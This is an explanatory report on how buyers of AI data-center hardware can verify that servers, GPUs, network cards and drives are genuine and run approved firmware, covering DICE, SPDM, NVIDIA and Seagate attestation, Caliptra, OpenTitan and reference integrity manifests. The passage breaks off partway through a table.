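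Much of this verification depends on what the buyer orders. A server's TPM is usually an optional extra, and some manufacturers make the platform certificate optional too. The NSA advises buyers to require both in the contract, and to require resellers to issue delta certificates for any hardware they change. The contract should also state that the buyer will treat a machine that fails the test as defective and return it.

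The agency suggests starting with a pilot, and testing randomly chosen machines until the process is fully automatic. Like Diamond and colleagues, it recommends running the test on an isolated network.

The return clause gives suppliers a reason to get their certificates right, because a wrong one can lose them the sale. But a sound Dell server can fail the test because a USB port is turned off, so the buyer should correct the settings and repeat the test before returning the server. Returning it also means giving up the evidence, so if the mismatch is suspicious, the buyer should at least keep the logs and may want an independent laboratory to examine the machine first.

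The reseller requirement may be difficult to meet with Dell servers because Dell's guides exclude resellers' changes from SCV. The NSA's test also leaves gaps for AI servers. In 2023 the agency listed signed firmware measurements, and components that prove their own identity, as technologies for a future version of its advice. A GPU with altered firmware could therefore pass the recommended test.

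### How widely do buyers use these checks?

Public evidence of adoption comes mostly from sellers. NCC Group noted in 2021 that Dell's customers had begun to require protection against tampering in transit. AHEAD, a company that prepares and installs data center equipment, advertises its use of SCV between the factory and the customer's rack. Dell's *Verify Servers Out-of-Band and at Scale* reports that SCV can check many servers remotely, including those with no operating system, and needs up to 95% less time than HPE's tool. The comparison measured only time, not whether the tools detected altered hardware.

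Dell sells SCV for PCs as a paid extra. The cloud version is available across Dell's business PCs, but the version that stores the certificate on the computer is limited to certain models in North America. *How to Use Secured Component Verification (on Cloud)* limits the service to 30 days after receipt, or until the hardware or startup firmware changes, if that happens first. If a reseller receives the PC first, the 30 days apply to the reseller, and Dell takes no responsibility for verification when the PC is then shipped to the user.

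None of these companies says how many machines buyers have checked, and neither they nor the NSA and NIST guides describe a real case in which a platform certificate exposed tampering. The lack of reported cases could mean that such tampering is rare, that few buyers run the checks, or that buyers who find tampering keep it private. The published evidence cannot distinguish between these explanations.

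## How does a GPU, drive or network card prove what it is?

The programs from Dell, HPE and Intel mostly compare names and serial numbers, which an intruder can copy onto a replacement card. A component with its own private key is much harder to imitate, because the verifier can send it a random number to sign and check the signature with a public key that the component's maker has certified. The Open Compute Project's *Attestation of System Components v1.1* (2023), a guide by engineers from companies including Microsoft, Google and IBM, describes such a key as a "trustworthy serial number".

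A key that never changes identifies the hardware but not the code running on it. A genuine network card with altered firmware can still sign with its key. DICE (Device Identifier Composition Engine) addresses this by making some of a component's keys depend on its firmware.

### How DICE turns code into keys

The Trusted Computing Group's *Hardware Requirements for a Device Identifier Composition Engine* (2024) sets out the method for designers of components that have no TPM. It starts from a *unique device secret*, a random number that differs from chip to chip. The manufacturer can store it in fuses inside the chip. Each time the component resets, DICE does the following:

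1. It hashes the first code that will run after it.
2. It combines that hash with the device secret to make a new secret, the *compound device identifier*.
3. It blocks all access to the device secret and erases any copies from memory.
4. It starts the code it has just measured and hands over the new secret.

The specification gives two formulas for combining the values:

CDI = H(UDS || H(FMC))

CDI = HMAC(UDS, H(FMC))

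Here CDI is the compound device identifier, UDS is the unique device secret, FMC is the first measured code, H is a hash function, and || joins two values end to end. HMAC is a hash that also takes a key, here the device secret, and it protects that secret better than a plain hash does. Manufacturers may use either formula because the choice doesn't affect whether their products work with other companies' products.

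With either formula, changing the chip or the code changes the result, and nobody can feasibly work backward from the result to the device secret. If malware replaces the first code, it receives a different secret. It can't compute the original code's secret because DICE locks the device secret before the malware starts.

Most components run more than one piece of code, so designers repeat the calculation. Pigweed's *Open Profile for DICE*, from Google's open-source project for small devices, specifies how to do this and how to make keys and certificates from the results. Take a network card that runs a bootloader and then its main firmware. Leaving out some inputs, the card computes two secrets:

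C1 = KDF(device secret, H(bootloader))

C2 = KDF(C1, H(main firmware))

A key derivation function (KDF) is a one-way calculation that produces new key material from a secret. The full version also includes the card's settings and operating mode, so a card that starts in debug mode gets different keys.

The card then makes key pair K0 from the device secret, K1 from C1 and K2 from C2. The maker certifies K0 at the factory. Whenever the card starts, it uses K0 to sign a certificate for K1, then destroys its working copy of K0's private key before the bootloader runs. The bootloader uses K1 to sign a certificate for K2. It must then lock or destroy C1, so that the main firmware receives only C2. A verifier can follow the certificates from K2 through K1 and K0 to the maker.

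| What differs | K0 | K1 | K2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Same | Same | Same |
| The main firmware | Same | Same | New |
| The bootloader | Same | New | New |
| The card itself, with identical code | New | New | New |

A security update changes the keys in the same way as malware does, and the certificates remain valid in both cases. If an intruder alters the main firmware, the unaltered bootloader will still sign a certificate for the new K2, and that certificate will contain the altered firmware's hash. The verifier therefore has to check the signatures and compare the hashes in the certificates with reference measurements. DICE prevents the altered firmware from getting a certificate with the original hash or using the original key.

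This depends on the earlier secrets staying secret. The Trusted Computing Group warns that if a component running approved firmware leaks its compound device identifier, an intruder may be able to impersonate the component. DICE also does not measure itself. Nobody can change it after manufacture in simple chips, but the manufacturer may be able to update it in complex ones. Those updates normally leave the keys unchanged, so the customer has to trust the manufacturer's control over the update process.

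The customer also has to trust the way the secret got into the chip. The Open Compute Project recommends that each component generate its own secret, but many manufacturers prefer to inject one because outside equipment is faster and can test randomness better across many chips. The project's guide requires manufacturers to disclose which method they used, so a buyer can ask.

### An SPDM exchange, step by step

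DICE creates keys and certificates, but the server also needs a way to ask for them. The usual one is SPDM (Security Protocol and Data Model), which the industry group DMTF develops and which became an international standard in February 2026 as ISO/IEC's *Information technology — Security protocol and data model (SPDM) collection* (2026). In an exchange, a *requester*, such as the server's main processor or its baseboard management controller, questions a *responder*, such as a network card. A full check under DMTF's *SPDM Specification* goes like this:

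1. *Agree on terms.* The server asks which versions of SPDM the card supports and what the card can do. The two then settle on a set of cryptographic algorithms.

2. *Get the certificates.* The server asks for a hash of the card's certificate chain. If it matches a chain that the server has already checked, the server can skip the download. Otherwise it fetches the whole chain and follows it to the maker's root.

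3. *Challenge the card.* The server sends a 32-byte random number. The card adds a random number of its own and signs a hash of the conversation so far.

4. *Get the measurements.* The server sends another random number and asks for hashes of the card's firmware and settings. The card signs them together with that number.

5. *Set up an encrypted session.* This step is optional. The two sides agree on temporary keys to protect the data they exchange afterward.

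An impostor could try to exploit the shortcut in step 2 by sending the hash of a genuine card's certificates, but it would fail the challenge because it doesn't have that card's private key.

In step 3, the server's random number stops an impostor from replaying an old answer, and the card's random number stops a malicious server from choosing exactly what the card signs. The signature also covers the earlier messages, so the server can tell if somebody on the connection altered them to force a weaker algorithm.

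A product can support SPDM without doing all of this. DMTF makes the certificate, challenge and measurement messages optional, and a component may send measurements without signing them. The Open Compute Project, however, requires components to sign challenges. A purchase contract should therefore specify signed challenges and signed measurements, since "SPDM support" alone could mean little more than the first step.

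A malicious card may be able to read or write the server's memory as soon as its main connection opens. The Open Compute Project's guide describes a server that keeps this connection closed while the cards start their own processors and respond to queries over a separate channel. The guide recommends that components be ready to report their capabilities within 15 seconds of receiving power.

de Freitas, Simplicio and colleagues (2026), in *A UEFI System with SPDM to Protect Against Unauthorized Device Connections*, built a simulated computer whose startup firmware checks every PCIe and USB device before allowing its use. A device that fails stays blocked while the rest of the computer continues to start. The checks increased the number of instructions during the firmware stage by an average of 13% and processor cycles by 8%. This is a modest cost, but the devices were simulated too, so the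 experiment doesn't show how quickly or reliably real cards would answer.

### How an NVIDIA GPU answers

NVIDIA's GPUs use these methods as part of *confidential computing*, which protects a customer's data from the company that runs the server. The main processor encrypts the memory of a virtual machine so that the host's software and administrators can't read it. Before the virtual machine sends data to a GPU, it needs to verify that the GPU is genuine and runs approved firmware.

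Gu, Valdez and colleagues (2026), in *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*, analyzed how this works on the H100, a GPU for AI data centers. NVIDIA publishes only part of the design, so the team, from IBM Research and Ohio State University, pieced the rest together from patents, open-source code and messages that they intercepted between the software and the GPU. They found a chain of five certificates:

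| Certificate | What its key does | Where the verifier gets it |
|---|---|---|
| Root | Anchors the whole chain | NVIDIA's driver, but the verifier substitutes its own copy |
| Model | Links the root to the levels below | NVIDIA's driver |
| Provisioner | Signs the identity certificates of individual GPUs | NVIDIA's driver |
| Device identity | Identifies one GPU | The GPU |
| Attestation | Signs that GPU's reports | The GPU |

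NVIDIA burns the device identity key into the chip during manufacturing. The GPU derives its attestation key from a secret stored in fuses and measurements of its firmware, much as DICE does. It signs the attestation key's certificate with the identity key.

The verifier runs inside the customer's virtual machine. It uses its own copy of the root certificate in case a compromised driver supplies a false one. It then checks the signatures and asks an online NVIDIA service whether NVIDIA has revoked any of the certificates, since a certificate for a stolen key still has a valid signature. An intruder might replay a reply from before the revocation. NVIDIA's *GPU Claims* describes a defense for the certificates on its firmware reference files, in which the verifier includes a nonce in its request and checks that the reply contains the same one.

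If the certificates pass, the verifier requests a report signed with the attestation key. The report has 64 measurement records, each with a hash of a piece of firmware or configuration. It also identifies the versions of the driver and the GPU's startup firmware, which the verifier uses to download the matching reference measurements from NVIDIA. If any record differs from its reference measurement, the GPU fails. Otherwise, the customer can let the GPU start work.

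This is much stronger than reading a GPU's model and serial number, but nearly all of it depends on trusting NVIDIA, which certifies the keys, runs the revocation service, supplies the reference measurements and writes the closed firmware that produces the report. Outsiders can inspect little of the process. Gu and colleagues could not establish for certain which processor inside the GPU performs the attestation, because an NVIDIA talk and NVIDIA's patents name different ones. They argue that this makes no difference to security, since both processors are inside the part of the GPU that customers have to trust anyway.

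The team's host had eight H100s, but its setup did not yet support confidential computing across several GPUs, so the team tested one GPU at a time. The results are good evidence about how a single H100 proves its identity, but much weaker evidence about a rack of 72 newer GPUs working together.

They also found that the host remains a risk after the GPU passes attestation. While the GPU is starting up, before attestation, it and the virtual machine use SPDM to agree on keys for their traffic. The contents of the driver's commands to the GPU were encrypted, but most of the metadata was not. An attacker who controlled the host could see when the driver issued commands, and might be able to make the GPU repeat, skip or reorder them. The team reported its findings to NVIDIA.

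### How a Seagate drive answers

Seagate's method is simpler. Diamond and colleagues tried it on the three hard drives in NIST's demonstration, using a version of Intel's verification tool that Seagate and Intel had adapted. Each drive left the factory with two certificates, one to prove its identity and one to report its firmware.

To check identity, the tool reads the drive's certificate and confirms that it chains to Seagate's root certificate. It then sends the drive a timestamp, which the drive signs. The sample certificate in NIST's guide contains the drive's serial number, so a buyer can compare the number on the drive's label with the one Seagate certified. A counterfeiter could copy the label and the certificate but could not sign the timestamp.

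To check the firmware, the tool sends the drive the server's name and a 16-byte random number. The drive signs a reply, and the tool extracts hashes of the firmware from it. In the NIST project, the tool compared these hashes with values built into it, whereas NVIDIA's verifier downloads current values for each firmware version. The guide describes no revocation check for the drives.

The timestamp is a weaker challenge than a random number because anyone can predict it. If a drive will sign any timestamp it receives, someone with brief access to it could collect signatures for future dates and program them into a fake. The fake would still fail the firmware check because nobody can predict that check's random number. Buyers should therefore run both checks, even if they only want to know whether the drive is genuine.

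### Which parts of an AI rack can answer?

Attestation coverage is best for parts that process or move data. NVIDIA's *Device Attestation and CoRIM-based Reference Measurement Sharing* lists SPDM support in three generations of ConnectX network cards, the BlueField-3 network processor and the NVLink 6 switch chip, which connects GPUs to each other. Gu and colleagues note that Intel's and AMD's confidential computing systems for main processors include remote attestation.

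| Part | Can it answer a signed challenge? | Source |
|---|---|---|
| GPU | Yes, on the H100 | Gu and colleagues, 2026 |
| Main processor (CPU) | Yes, on Intel and AMD processors with confidential computing | Gu and colleagues, 2026 |
| Network card | Yes, on ConnectX-7, ConnectX-8, ConnectX-9 and BlueField-3 | NVIDIA, 2026 |
| Switch | Yes, on the NVLink 6 switch chip | NVIDIA, 2026 |
| Drive | Yes, on the Seagate drives that NIST tested | Diamond and colleagues, 2022 |
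| Memory module | Not shown; the tools only read its identifiers | Diamond and colleagues, 2022 |
| Power supply | Not shown; the tools only read its identifiers | Diamond and colleagues, 2022 |
| Retimer | Not shown; absent from NVIDIA's list | NVIDIA, 2026 |
| Cable | No, if it is a plain copper cable with no chip that can sign | None needed |

A "yes" applies only to the named products. de Freitas and colleagues wrote in May 2026 that companies including AMD, NVIDIA, HPE and Intel were still designing and producing hardware with SPDM. One older network card could therefore leave an attestation gap in a rack that otherwise has none. The entry for Intel and AMD processors also doesn't cover racks like the Vera Rubin NVL72, which use NVIDIA's own processors.

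The evidence on drives, memory modules and power supplies dates from 2022, and newer models may do better. Until a maker demonstrates a signed answer on the exact model, a buyer should assume that the part can only report its name and serial number. The high-bandwidth memory in a GPU is a partial exception. It has no separate proof of identity here, but it sits inside the GPU's package, which makes it much harder to replace than a memory module in a socket.

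*Retimers*, small chips that clean up and resend fast signals between boards, deserve attention because data passes through them. Many data center cables also contain a chip that reports the cable's maker and serial number, but this text can be copied unless the chip also holds a key.

Even a fan could have a certificate under the protocol, since DMTF's specification gives a fan as an example of a device. But the fan would need a chip that can protect a key and sign with it, and someone would have to certify that key at the factory, which is hard to justify for a cheap part.

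Even if a component can attest to its identity, the buyer needs a way to query it. On NVIDIA's switch trays, administrators send the request through the baseboard management controller, which returns the certificates and signed measurements, according to NVIDIA's documentation. If the buyer's own verifier chooses the nonce and checks the signature, a compromised controller can block the response but can't forge it. But a compromised controller could display a false "verified" message, which would fool a buyer who checks nothing else.

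### Why separate proofs do not show one machine

If every GPU, network card, switch and drive in a delivered rack gives a correct answer, the verifier has confirmed that it can reach a set of genuine parts, but not yet that they are the parts the factory installed or that all of them are in this rack.

The simplest problem is that genuine parts can be swapped between machines. A repair contractor could exchange the network cards of two servers, or fit a used GPU from another customer's machine, and each part would still pass. The Open Compute Project says attestation in its design "is not hierarchical". Each component attests only to itself, and a card with other devices attached may pass on their messages without attesting to those devices. The server can build an inventory of the parts that have passed and compare it with an expected list, but the project's guide makes that comparison optional.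 The guide also mentions a policy of accepting a component the first time it appears and checking later measurements against the first ones. Like any baseline made on delivery, this misses earlier swaps.

A list of the parts' public keys solves the mixing problem. The newer platform certificates can hold this list, or a buyer can record the keys on delivery and keep a signed list for each server. SPDM offers another option. A component can have up to eight slots for certificate chains, and the first normally holds the maker's chain. A system maker or owner can use the others to add its own certificate for the component. Some hardware does not allow this. NVIDIA (2026) states that the external root-of-trust chips in its network equipment do not support third-party attestation certificates.

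Even a complete list of keys can't rule out a *relay*. An intruder could remove a genuine network card, put a lookalike in its place and hide the genuine card in a machine nearby. When the server sends a challenge, the lookalike forwards it to the genuine card and returns the signed answer. The server accepts the lookalike because the signature is valid, the random number is fresh and the key is on the list. The lookalike can then read or alter the traffic that passes through it.

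If the server agrees on session keys with the genuine component and encrypts all sensitive data with them, a lookalike between them can forward the data but can't read it. This works for a GPU that supports confidential computing. It helps less with a component that still accepts unencrypted traffic after the challenge, and even a well-protected session doesn't show where the genuine component is.

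Combining the results in one document doesn't show this either. Intel offers a service that checks the main processor's evidence, sends the GPU's evidence to NVIDIA's service and puts both results into a single signed token. A customer's software can then make one decision about both chips, but two verifiers have still checked separate sets of evidence, and the token doesn't measure the distance between the chips.

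A relay is difficult to detect by measuring how long the answer takes. A signal in optical fiber needs about two microseconds to travel to a card 200 meters away and back. A small security processor can take far longer than that to compute a signature, and the time may vary from one attempt to the next, so the server would have trouble telling a card in its own slot from one in the next building. To rule out a relay, a buyer may have to open some of the servers and compare what is in each slot with the factory's photographs and drawings.

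## What do open roots of trust such as Caliptra and OpenTitan add?

A customer who relies on an attestation report signed by an NVIDIA H100 has to trust hardware and firmware that outsiders can inspect very little. An open root of trust has a design that anyone can read, test and criticize. The two main examples are Caliptra and OpenTitan. Caliptra is a block of circuitry, with its own firmware, that chip makers build into their processors, GPUs and other chips. OpenTitan's first product is a complete security chip that sits on the circuit board beside the parts it protects.

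### Why four companies agreed on one block

A cloud company may buy processors, GPUs, network cards and drives from a dozen makers, each with its own root of trust. *Caliptra*, a root-of-trust specification from the CHIPS Alliance, an industry group for open chip designs, notes that some of these are proprietary and others follow only parts of the many available standards. The company's security team would have to study each one separately, if the maker allowed it.

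AMD, Google, Microsoft and NVIDIA established Caliptra in 2022. According to Microsoft's announcement *Caliptra 2.1* (Bryankel, 2025), they did so because public designs earn more trust and a shared design lets companies concentrate their security work on one block. Confidential computing added some urgency because, as the Open Compute Project's *Cloud security integrating trust into every chip* explains, it requires every chip to prove that it is trustworthy.

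Suppliers may also have had a commercial reason to join. SemiAnalysis' *Caliptra* predicted that Microsoft and Google would require the block in all the computing, networking and storage controller chips they buy. The prediction was based on conversations with engineers at the 2022 launch, not on a published purchasing rule.

The companies made agreement easier by keeping the first version small. It gives a chip an identity, stores measurements and signs reports. Chip makers are meant to use the code unmodified. Anyone can contribute, but CHIPS Alliance's *Caliptra* slides from 2025 show that the four founders make up the technical committee, which settles major issues by a three-quarters vote.

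Open roots of trust such as Caliptra and OpenTitan are built into each chip because a separate root of trust is easier to bypass. According to CHIPS Alliance, a reasonably skilled attacker with physical access can defeat a separate chip's checks by placing an interposer on its connection to flash memory. The internal block takes up only about a quarter of a square millimeter of silicon and creates its chain of keys in under 200 milliseconds, according to CHIPS Alliance's version 2.0 specification.

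### How Caliptra creates its identities

Caliptra uses DICE but adds a step in which the owner contributes a secret. CHIPS Alliance describes the process in its version 2.1 specification.

1. *Recover the chip secret.* Fuses in the chip hold an encrypted random seed. When the chip powers on, Caliptra's hardware decrypts the seed with a key built into its circuits, uses the result to derive the next key and immediately erases it. Software never sees the secret.

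2. *Create the factory identity.* This key pair, called IDevID, stays the same for the life of the chip. The chip maker certifies its public half during manufacturing, and only Caliptra's read-only startup code can use the private half.

3. *Create the owner's identity.* Caliptra derives a second key pair, LDevID, from the chip secret and any random data, or *field entropy*, that the owner has added. The factory identity signs its certificate.

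4. *Create a key for the first firmware.* This key depends on the owner's identity, a hash of the first firmware, the chip's security state (such as whether debugging is enabled) and the public key of the owner who approved the firmware. The owner's identity signs the certificate.

5. *Create a key for the main firmware.* The first firmware derives this key and signs its certificate, following the usual DICE pattern.

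Both the chip maker and the owner sign Caliptra's firmware. If the chip's fuses contain a hash of the owner's public key, Caliptra rejects any firmware the owner has not signed. The owner can therefore stop the maker from installing an update without approval, but only after somebody has correctly programmed the fuses.

Other parts of the chip also need keys. For example, a GPU's management firmware may have to answer an SPDM challenge from the server. The firmware can ask Caliptra to derive an identity for it and sign the answer, through a service called the *DICE Protection Environment*. A verifier can trace the signature back to the factory, and Caliptra produces it without exposing the chip secret to the firmware.

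### What the owner's secret protects against

A factory worker who copies a GPU's chip secret before the GPU ships can derive the factory identity and impersonate that GPU from anywhere. A replacement certificate won't help because the secret never changes.

Field entropy limits the damage. When the GPU arrives, the owner has it program fresh random data into its fuses. After the next reset, the GPU has a new LDevID that the thief can't derive without the new data. The owner records that identity and checks the GPU against it from then on.

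The thief can still use the stolen factory identity to sign a certificate for a false LDevID, so the owner must reject any LDevID that isn't on the recorded list. Registration is the weak point, because a thief who is already between the GPU and the registration server could submit a false key. CHIPS Alliance therefore tells owners not to rely on the factory identity alone during registration. Connecting to the GPU directly, on an isolated network, would make this attack harder.

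The two 16-byte slots for this data can't be rewritten, so a second-hand buyer may find both already used. Owners don't have to use the slots, and if they don't, LDevID protects them no better than the factory identity. A buyer who wants this protection has to make filling a slot part of the acceptance process.

### What Caliptra does not measure itself

In the original arrangement, now called *passive mode*, Caliptra depends on other code in the chip to load its firmware, which Caliptra verifies, and to supply measurements of the chip's other firmware. If that code supplies false measurements, Caliptra will sign them, much as a TPM would. CHIPS Alliance's list of threats includes this attack but gives no countermeasure for it.

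*Caliptra Security Assessment*, an NCC Group review by Kisliakov, Puncer Kugler and colleagues (2023), draws the stronger conclusion that measurements in this mode really start with the code that loads Caliptra's firmware, so a buyer has to trust that code too.

The newer *subsystem mode* gives Caliptra more control. Caliptra verifies its own firmware, then a signed list of the chip's other firmware, then the program for a second small controller. That controller fetches the remaining firmware and submits each piece to Caliptra for approval. A buyer should ask which mode a chip uses, because a chip described as "containing Caliptra" could use either.

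### What each version added

| Version | Main additions |
|---|---|
| 1.0 | Identity, measurement and signed reports |
| 1.1 | Faster signature checks and new signing commands |
| 1.2 | Approval of other firmware against a signed list |
| 2.0 | The security subsystem, firmware recovery and post-quantum signatures |
| 2.1 | Post-quantum key exchange and key management for storage |

The table follows CHIPS Alliance's *Caliptra releases*. The subsystem arrived in version 2.0. Microsoft presented it as part of version 2.1, but it was comparing 2.1 with 1.0.

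*Post-quantum cryptography* uses algorithms designed to resist attacks by future quantum computers. It matters for hardware because a chip's certificates may need to remain trustworthy for many years. Caliptra's newer certificates carry two signatures, one conventional and one post-quantum. Version 2.1 added ML-KEM, a post-quantum method for two parties to agree on a secret key.

Microsoft developed the storage feature, L.O.C.K., with Google and the drive makers Samsung, Kioxia and Solidigm. Many drives encrypt everything they store, and L.O.C.K. moves control of the encryption keys from the drive's ordinary firmware into Caliptra. It also lets a drive produce signed evidence that it has erased its keys, so a data center discarding a drive would have better evidence that any model weights on it are unreadable.

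The complete Caliptra 2.1 subsystem has about 1.64 million logic gates, around 62% of which handle cryptography and keys (Bryankel). CHIPS Alliance members are working on version 2.2, which adds a USB connection for loading firmware and more extensive design tests (CHIPS Alliance, 2026).

### Which chips contain Caliptra?

The public record is much clearer about plans to use Caliptra than about which products contain it. In the version 2.0 specification, CHIPS Alliance lists commitments to build Caliptra into Google's and Microsoft's own cloud chips and AMD's server products. Bryankel reports broad adoption since version 1.0 but doesn't name any chips. A company's seat on the committee also doesn't show that its current products contain Caliptra. NVIDIA is a founder, for example, but the H100's attestation uses NVIDIA's own design.

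One supplier, Axiado, does specify which Caliptra version its product uses. Axiado makes security and management chips for servers, and offers Caliptra 1.0 as an option in its Trusted Control/Compute Unit. It also reports demonstrating this combination with servers based on two generations of AMD's EPYC processors. Caliptra was in Axiado's chip, so the demonstration is not evidence that the EPYC processors contained it.

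A buyer's contract should list more than the name Caliptra. It should give the operating mode and the separate version numbers of the hardware, read-only code and updatable firmware, because a security fix may apply to only one of the three.

### OpenTitan as a separate chip

OpenTitan's first chip, Earl Grey, is a small secure computer with its own processor and memory, manufactured by Nuvoton. Google started the OpenTitan project about seven years before the chip reached customers, and lowRISC, a nonprofit company in Cambridge, England, now runs it. Google's *OpenTitan shipping in production* (March 4, 2026) announced that Chromebooks containing the chip were on sale.

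Earl Grey's read-only code checks the signature on the next stage of firmware. That stage then checks the owner's firmware and limits what that firmware can access. Ownership can pass from one company to another, and the new owner can approve its own updates without the manufacturer also signing them, whereas Caliptra's firmware always needs the manufacturer's signature.

A buyer can purchase an OpenTitan chip and examine it on a test bench without the rest of the server. Caliptra is harder to isolate because it occupies a tiny part of someone else's processor, but this position lets it observe that processor's startup more directly than a separate chip, which relies on exposed connections. A server can use both. OpenTitan also has a design, Darjeeling, for integration into a larger chip, and Caliptra's developers are adapting some OpenTitan circuits for their own block.

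Google said in March that it was preparing OpenTitan for its data centers and expected deployment later in 2026. In July, lowRISC (2026) reported that Earl Grey was in mass production but named only Chromebooks as a product that contained it. A November research paper co-written by several former Google engineers did the same. Neither reported that data center use had begun, so OpenTitan's record in the field comes from laptops for now.

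### NCC Group's review of Caliptra

Microsoft hired NCC Group to review Caliptra in August and September 2023, before version 1.0. Two consultants spent 30 person-days on the read-only memory (ROM) code and the firmware. They referred to the hardware design when necessary, but it was not formally part of the review. NCC Group reported 26 vulnerabilities in its public summary.

The most serious flaw was in the code that verifies firmware. Malicious code elsewhere in the chip could interfere with the circuit that computes hashes, so that Caliptra checked a clean firmware image but loaded a malicious one. Other flaws affected the service that creates identities for the rest of the chip. One allowed changes to one program's record to affect the measurements reported for another.

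Kisliakov and colleagues praised the choice of Rust, a programming language that prevents many common memory errors. But the code had hundreds of sections that switch off some of Rust's checks, and the consultants did not have time to review them all. They found only one memory error, which had low impact.

They were less satisfied with the defenses against *fault injection*, in which an attacker briefly disturbs a chip's power or clock to make it skip or misread an instruction. Caliptra protected only some important functions. They argued that software defenses can only lower an attacker's chance of success, and that someone who holds the chip can keep trying. They considered hardware sensors more effective.

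The developers fixed every reported flaw by October 13, including a new one the consultants found during retesting. This is a good result for an early version, but it is little evidence of the quality of code added since then, or of how well a chip maker has connected Caliptra to the rest of a processor.

### The flaws published in 2026

A publicly disclosed security flaw in Caliptra, CVE-2026-11836, affects the feature that lets a chip maker unlock a finished chip to diagnose a fault. An engineer unlocks the chip by presenting a signed token. According to the US National Vulnerability Database (NVD) entry *CVE-2026-11836 Detail* (2026), Caliptra did not properly check which device the token was for. Someone with access to the chip maker's signing service could use a token issued for one device to unlock another that trusted the same signing key.

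The flaw has little practical effect. An outsider without access to the signing service can't exploit it, tokens still can't be reused, and devices that trust a different key are safe. The Caliptra project rates its severity at 1.8 out of 10. It affects only subsystem mode, in versions 2.0.0 to 2.0.2 and 2.1.0 to 2.1.1 of the read-only code and in some versions of the updatable firmware.

Another flaw bears more directly on provenance. OSV's *CVE-2026-11835*, from a public vulnerability database, describes a gap between checking Caliptra's firmware and loading it. An attacker who already controlled the chip's second controller could alter the firmware in between, and the altered code would run while a verifier still saw a valid signature and the original firmware's hash. A third flaw, rated high in OSV's *CVE-2026-5818* (2026), allowed a firmware update for that second controller to bypass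 Caliptra's check.

Updates can fix the firmware but not the read-only code in chips that have already left the factory. Buyers of chips with affected versions should ask the maker how it limits the remaining risk.

### AI agents join the reviewers

*Mjolnir* (MacDonald, Lundin and colleagues, 2026) presents a system of AI agents that reads a root of trust's code, looks for flaws and tries to demonstrate them in the project's own test software. The researchers ran it on Caliptra, OpenTitan and OpenPRoT, an open firmware project for servers. The projects' maintainers confirmed 64 findings as previously unknown security-relevant bugs, including eight in OpenTitan.

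That total overstates the number of separate bugs, because 37 of the findings came from repeated scans of the same Caliptra firmware and the team did not remove duplicates between scans. It also includes missing safeguards that an attacker could exploit only with some further ability, such as physical access. The agents also missed many bugs, with the better of two AI models finding 17 of 34 known bugs in a test on Caliptra's March 2026 firmware.

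The scrutiny was not fully independent, since four of the five authors did the work while at Google, one of Caliptra's founders. Still, it is strong evidence that the earlier reviews missed flaws. A scan of Caliptra's main firmware cost only about $8 to $180, depending on the model, so any customer could now pay for one.

*SYNFI* (2022), a study of OpenTitan's resistance to fault injection, acknowledges that an open design also helps attackers look for weaknesses. The usual reply is that defenders find and fix the flaws first. That works well before manufacturing and for updatable firmware, but less well for read-only code, because a public fix can point attackers to a flaw that older chips will always have. MacDonald and colleagues withheld the details of their new findings partly for this reason.

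### Does the public design match the chip?

Even a flawless public design doesn't show what a factory made. Caliptra's hardware source describes the circuit's logic, which a chip maker's engineers must turn into gates, lay out on silicon and send to a factory. CHIPS Alliance excludes manufacturing, physical defenses and the testing of finished chips from its specification. The chip maker also supplies the memory, the fuses and the source of random noise, and a poor noise source could make keys predictable even if the public code were correct.

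Someone could also deliberately change the design, for instance by adding a hidden circuit. Attestation wouldn't rule this out, because an altered Caliptra block with a properly certified key could report exactly the measurements the buyer expects.

Defenders of open designs point out that buyers of closed chips can't check the design or the factory's work. With an open root of trust, outsiders can at least examine the design, and reviews of Caliptra found flaws that its developers then fixed. This is a good argument for choosing an open design over a comparable closed one, but it doesn't make the finished chip any easier to verify.

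Audits can narrow the gap a little. A product must pass an audit before its maker may claim to use Caliptra, according to Keysight's *Caliptra Audits for OCP S.A.F.E. and CRA Readiness*, though Keysight sells such audits. Many makers combine this audit with a review under the Open Compute Project's SAFE program. NCC Group did its 2023 work under that program, and its *OCP SAFE how to* cautions that a SAFE report only assures readers that somebody carried out a review by a standard method. An auditor also cannot tell from a company's design files what the factory did afterward.

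Testing finished chips gives more direct evidence. Fraunhofer AISEC, a German security research institute, examined engineering samples and production chips of OpenTitan with the design teams at Google, lowRISC and Nuvoton. The institute's announcement, *Independent evaluation of the world's first open-source silicon Root of Trust (RoT)*, reports that the work led to several hardening measures and better tools for future chips. The announcement doesn't list the weaknesses or say how difficult the attacks were, so outsiders can't judge how well the production chip performed. It describes tests of resistance to attack but no comparison of the finished circuits with the public source.

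Google says a customer can have OpenTitan chips manufactured independently. A large cloud company could then choose the factory and supervise each step, so it would not have to trust the chip vendor. It would still have to trust the factory, and few buyers could afford the project.

A laboratory could go further by opening a sample chip, photographing its layers and comparing them with the layout sent to the factory. The public source would help its engineers understand what each circuit should do, but they would also need the layout, which makers of commercial processors rarely share. The test also destroys the chip, so the buyer would have to assume that the chips in its servers match the samples.

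## Who vouches for the measurements that count as good?

Suppose a server reports, with a valid signature, that its startup firmware has the hash 7c1a. The buyer can't tell whether the firmware is good without knowing which hash good firmware should have. The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF) does not settle who should supply that hash. In its *Remote Integrity Verification of Network Devices Containing Trusted Platform Modules*, authentic software typically means software from an authority that the administrator trusts, such as the device's manufacturer.

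The expected hashes usually arrive in a *reference integrity manifest* (RIM), a signed file of the measurements that good firmware should produce.

### What a manifest contains

The Trusted Computing Group's *TCG PC Client Reference Integrity Manifest Specification* (2024) sets out the format for machines with a TPM. Each manifest is a bundle of files:

- The *Base RIM* identifies the manifest's creator, the product and the firmware version. It also contains a hash of every other file in the bundle, and the creator signs it.
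- One or more *Support RIMs* hold the expected measurements.

Changing a Support RIM changes its hash, so the signature on the Base RIM protects the whole bundle.

The expected measurements normally take the form of an *event log*. As a server starts, its firmware logs each measurement it sends to the TPM. The TPM's registers hold only the combined results, so a verifier needs the log to see the individual hashes. A manufacturer can save the log from a good machine and use it as the Support RIM. If the device can't provide a suitable log, the manufacturer can save the final register values instead.

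The server's maker signs the first bundle. A reseller that installs an operating system, or a network card with its own startup code, adds and signs a supplemental bundle. The reseller must not delete the earlier bundles, because investigators may need them to trace an unauthorized change.

A reseller that supplies a complete new log vouches for every measurement in it, including those it cannot check. The Trusted Computing Group therefore also allows partial logs, in which each company lists only the measurements it can support. If two companies give different values for the same measurement, the verifier's owner has to decide which one to believe.

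### One match and one unexplained hash

Take the server with the EN-200 network card again. The table shows two entries from its startup, with invented and shortened hashes:

| What the firmware measured | TPM register | Hash in the manifest | Hash in the server's log | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main startup firmware | 0 | 7c1a | 7c1a | Match |
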